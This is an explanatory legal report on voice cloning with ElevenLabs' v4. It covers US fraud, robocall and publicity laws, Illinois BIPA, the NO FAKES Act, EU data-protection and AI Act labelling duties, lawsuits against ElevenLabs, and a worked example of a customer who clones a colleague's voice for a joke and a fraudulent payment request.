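Voice cloning raises three separate legal questions: whether the user was allowed to clone the person's voice, whether the user was allowed to use each clip as they did, and whether ElevenLabs is responsible for the user's misuse. For example, an actor who agreed to a clone can still object to an advertisement made with it, and a customer can commit fraud without making ElevenLabs responsible.

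### Fraud, impersonation and robocalls in the United States

No general federal law forbids cloning a voice. Federal law deals mainly with how people use the clone. The wire fraud statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to use interstate phone lines or the internet in a scheme to get money by deception. It applies whether the caller uses a cloned voice or imitates the voice without software. Prosecutors have to prove intent to defraud, but the scheme does not have to succeed.

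Some state laws also cover impersonation without theft. California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without their consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone.

In February 2024, weeks after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use an artificial voice generally need prior consent from the person they phone, except in emergencies. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully.

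This rule requires consent from the person who receives the call. A company could break the law by calling people who had not agreed to automated calls, even if the actor whose voice it cloned had given her permission. It could also use a stolen voice without breaking this particular law, provided it called only people who had agreed to such calls. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation in such suits, but they may well reach the same result because a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

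These laws apply mainly to the caller. ElevenLabs would normally be liable for helping a fraud only with proof that it knowingly assisted. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a terrorism case, the Supreme Court held that providing a general service was not enough, even though the companies knew that some users were terrorists. In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a lower standard for impersonation, under which companies would be liable if they had "reason to know" that someone was using their product for it. Whether the commission has adopted that proposal is unconfirmed.

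### State voice rights

Most claims over a copied voice rely on the right of publicity, which comes from state law. The law firm Wiley's overview *Is This Real?* (September 2026) describes it as protection against the unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. The singer Bette Midler won a case in 1988 after Ford's advertising agency hired another singer to imitate her. Midler's voice was famous and the imitation was used to sell cars, whereas an office worker whose colleague makes a joke clip of her voice may be unable to show either fame or commercial use.

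Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including a simulation that listeners can readily identify. Anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice available to the public without authorisation can be held liable, as can anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

ElevenLabs has a good defence to a claim over supplying a cloning tool, because voice banking, dubbing and repairing one's own recordings are all authorised uses. A website that offered only clones of living singers without their permission would have a much weaker defence. Courts have had little chance to decide where the line falls, but a case from November 2026 may help. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that the company that manages Presley's estate has sued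 Suno, an AI music generator.

Federal intellectual property law gives speakers less protection. Copyright covers a recording of a voice but not the voice itself, so uploading someone's audiobook may infringe copyright even if the clone's new sentences do not. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that when two voice actors sued the voice company Lovo, the court dismissed their trademark claim because Lovo sold the voices as a product and did not use them as a brand. The court also dismissed a false advertising claim because Lovo had truthfully described the voices as clones of real actors, but it let the actors' claims under New York's privacy and consumer laws go ahead.

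### When a clone may be a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a person's voiceprint, so the duty applies before any speech is generated. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher.

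If making an instant clone involves collecting a voiceprint, the consent tick-box does not satisfy BIPA when a customer clones another person's voice, because the customer ticks the box and the release has to come from the speaker or someone with legal authority to act for her.

BIPA does not define "voiceprint", so whether cloning a voice creates one depends largely on how the system works. A speaker embedding could well be a voiceprint, because speaker-recognition software uses the same kind of list of numbers to identify people. A prompt of audio codes is closer to a compressed recording, and a recording alone is probably not a voiceprint. ElevenLabs has not published which design v4 uses.

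ElevenLabs might argue that it uses the recording to generate speech and never to identify anyone. *Delgado v. Meta Platforms* weakens that argument. Varona (2026), in *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, reported in June that a federal judge in California had refused to rule for Meta before trial. The judge did not find that Meta broke the law. But Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that companies face a real risk if they process voice data in ways that could identify people, even if they never identify anyone.

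ElevenLabs' own safeguards may add to the problem. The company has to compare voices to find out whether an upload matches a blocked celebrity or a protected voice in its library, and comparing voices looks much more like identification than generating speech does. ElevenLabs could therefore need a release from the person whose voice was uploaded, even though the check protects someone else.

### The NO FAKES Act

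The NO FAKES Act, a bill that the Senate had not passed as of early December 2026, would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on 24 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

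If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill would apply only to conduct that occurs at least 180 days after it becomes law, so even if it were signed this week, it would not take effect until June 2027.

The U.S. Senate's amended *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) covers a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice. A rough clone from a ten-second clip might not qualify. Anyone who made a replica covered by the bill available to the public without permission could be liable if they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence. The bill has exceptions for uses including news, commentary, satire and parody.

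A toolmaker would be liable for offering the public a product or service that meets any one of these conditions:

1. Its primary design is to produce replicas of a "specifically identified" person without authorisation.
2. It has only limited commercially significant use apart from that.
3. The company promotes it for that purpose, or knows that a partner is doing so.

To be liable, the toolmaker must also know that its product fits one of these descriptions, or deliberately avoid knowing. If the product fits none of them, a safe harbour means the company would not be liable under the bill for an unauthorised replica merely because it supplied the tool.

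Eleven v4 would probably fall within the safe harbour because it accepts any voice and has many legitimate uses, and ElevenLabs tells customers to get consent. An app built on v4 and advertised as a way to impersonate your boss on a call to his bank probably would not. ElevenLabs would have a weaker defence if it knew about that advertising and was working with the app's developer.

Under the bill, a company that is not an online service would owe at least $25,000 per unlawful product, or the victim's losses plus the company's profits from the violation, whichever is greater. An individual who published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over their users' content, would not block claims under the bill, because the bill counts as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230.

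The bill would do less about phone scams than its supporters suggest. Blackburn said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit people's voices. But a scam call to one parent probably would not be public in the way a fake celebrity advertisement clearly would be, so the parent would still have to rely on fraud law.

It would be more useful to performers. A licence for a living person's voice could last no more than ten years, and it would need a signature from that person or their representative and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. That would help someone like the actor who agreed only to a museum guide. After a person's death, their heirs would control the right for ten years, with renewals for up to 70 years if they kept using the voice publicly.

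The NO FAKES Act would leave the ELVIS Act in place. It would override some state claims about digital replicas in expressive works but preserve laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including those on tools for making replicas. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* calls a new procedure for contesting removals the most significant change from earlier versions. Someone whose parody is removed from a website could use the procedure to ask the site to restore it.

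### Data protection and labelling in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a recording of an identifiable living person as personal data. Anyone who uses the recording needs a legal ground, such as the speaker's consent or a legitimate interest that her rights do not outweigh. They usually have to tell her that they are using it, and she can often require them to delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

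The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so someone who clones his brother's voice for a birthday message may be exempt. This exemption does not cover companies that provide the means of processing personal data, so ElevenLabs would still have duties towards the brother.

EU law gives biometric data stricter protection only when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. ElevenLabs' voice captcha seems to do this, but generating speech from a clone may not, so the EU rule may be narrower than the reading of Illinois law that Meta is contesting.

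Article 50 of the EU's AI Act adds two duties. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark the output in a form that software can detect. People who use such a system professionally must disclose a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet disclosure is enough. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

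Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to give systems on the market before that date until 2 December to add the marks, but they did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes. It is unconfirmed whether the final amendment kept the December date, but this should matter little for v4, which came out on 28 September. ElevenLabs could claim the extra time only by arguing that v4 was an update to an existing system.

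ElevenLabs' SynthID watermark and signed metadata are both ways to meet the marking duty. The Act also requires marking methods to be interoperable as far as technically feasible, so regulators could object that only ElevenLabs' detector can read the watermark.

Consent does not remove the duty to disclose. If the podcaster published a commercial show in Berlin, her corrected sentence about the bridge would probably count as a deepfake, even though the voice was hers and the date was correct. A line in the episode notes might not be enough, because the Act requires clear disclosure by the time a person first encounters the content.

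### What ElevenLabs' terms can settle

ElevenLabs makes the customer responsible for getting permission, through the consent tick-box and its *Prohibited Use Policy*. If a customer lied about having consent, ElevenLabs can delete the clone, close the account and claim that the customer broke the contract.

Many contracts of this type also contain an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the company's losses. If a court ordered ElevenLabs to pay the colleague $1,000 under Illinois law, an indemnity could let the company recover that money from the customer without reducing what the colleague received. The company would recover nothing if the customer had paid with a stolen card and disappeared.

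The terms cannot waive the colleague's rights because she never agreed to them, and a customer's false statement does not count as her consent. Under EU law, a contract between ElevenLabs and a podcast-editing company can divide data protection tasks between them, but regulators will look at who actually decides why and how to use the recordings.

The terms still have some value as evidence because they help ElevenLabs argue that it did not design its service for unauthorised cloning and did not know about a particular clone. That argument gets weaker once somebody has reported the clone. ElevenLabs should have learned from general publicity, such as the Consumer Reports study, that some customers lie, but that publicity would not identify them.

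### Lawsuits against ElevenLabs

Voice actors and other speakers have sued ElevenLabs at least twice over voices that the company allegedly used itself. No lawsuit against ElevenLabs over a clone made by a customer seems to be public, so its liability for customers' misuse remains largely untested.

In August 2024, the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, along with two authors and a publisher, sued ElevenLabs in Delaware. They alleged that it had made two of its ready-made voices from the narrators' recordings without consent or payment. Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024) reports that the company let customers use these voices, called "Bella" and "Adam", for free. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits, the case included a claim about copyright management information, such as the title and author attached to a work. The judge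 refused ElevenLabs' request to move the case to New York.

The narrators and ElevenLabs reached a confidential settlement in August 2025, according to a later complaint against the company. Their *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the case permanently, with each side paying its own costs. The settlement left the main question undecided and is not an admission that the narrators were right.

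The later complaint, Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), concerns training data. The law firm filed it in federal court in Illinois on 11 May for seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators. The plaintiffs allege that ElevenLabs took their published recordings, extracted their voiceprints and used them to train its models without notice or a written release. They also bring claims under Illinois publicity and consumer laws.

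The plaintiffs interpret BIPA as allowing each person to recover separately under five of its parts. That would be $5,000 per person for negligent violations and $25,000 per person for intentional or reckless ones. The seven named plaintiffs would receive between $35,000 and $175,000 in total, but they want to represent a larger class. A class of 10,000 people would receive between $50 million and $250 million. The plaintiffs also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy the affected models or retrain them without the data.

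The plaintiffs' hardest task may be proving that the models contain voiceprints. The complaint describes the voiceprints as "encoded in or operationalized through the parameters" of the models, but training on thousands of speakers does not necessarily leave a separate record of each one. The plaintiffs may not need such a record if ElevenLabs made speaker embeddings during training, since BIPA also regulates the collection of voiceprints. Evidence about the company's undisclosed training methods could settle the question.

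The complaint lists model families up to v3, because v4 did not exist when the plaintiffs filed it. No one has confirmed whether ElevenLabs trained v4 on the same recordings. No ruling in the case seems to be public. Capitol News Illinois reported that related suits named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other large companies, and that none of the defendants, including ElevenLabs, had responded to its request for comment. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that by August, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss similar claims.

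### The colleague's voicemail

The table applies these rules to the customer who cloned his colleague.

| Question | Circus joke | Payment request |
|---|---|---|
| Could he clone her voice? | Not under ElevenLabs' terms; Illinois or EU law may also require her consent or another legal ground | The same |
| Could he use the clip? | Possibly, if it stays private and does no serious harm | No, it is fraud even if nobody pays |
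| Is ElevenLabs answerable? | Possibly for collecting her voiceprint, but probably not for the joke | The same, with more risk if it ignored an earlier report |

He broke his contract with ElevenLabs when he falsely confirmed that she had agreed, and he would have broken it even if he had never generated a clip. He was allowed to listen to the voicemail on his phone, but having it did not give him permission to clone her voice.

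The joke may still be lawful in much of the United States. He sold nothing, and a chat among eight colleagues probably doesn't count as the public. If everyone knew it was a joke, she would struggle to show that it damaged her reputation. The joke could be unlawful if her manager believed the clip and gave her job to someone else, or if it was part of a campaign of harassment. Her employer could discipline him in any case.

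In the EU, he might argue that the joke was a personal activity, which would exempt him from both the GDPR and the duty to disclose a deepfake. Sharing it in a work chat weakens that argument. ElevenLabs would have to mark the audio however a court ruled.

The payment request is much simpler. He intended to get $4,800 by deception, so it doesn't matter whether the clone was convincing or whether the accounts department paid. Prosecutors would need an interstate communication for a federal charge, and his request to ElevenLabs' servers might qualify even if the phone message never left the state. State fraud law would cover a purely local scheme. A real consent form from his colleague would not help him unless she had also agreed to ask for the money, and then prosecutors might charge them both.

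ElevenLabs probably would not be liable for the fraud if it had no warning. Any claim she had under BIPA would be separate, and it would be the same for the joke as for the fraud, because it would arise when the company collected her voiceprint, before he typed either message.

If she had reported the clone after hearing the joke and ElevenLabs had left it in his account for the rest of the week, the company would have known about a specific unauthorised clone before he used it to ask for money. That might still not prove that the company meant to help him, but it would give her or her employer a much stronger argument that the company was negligent. She should therefore report the clone in writing and keep a dated copy.
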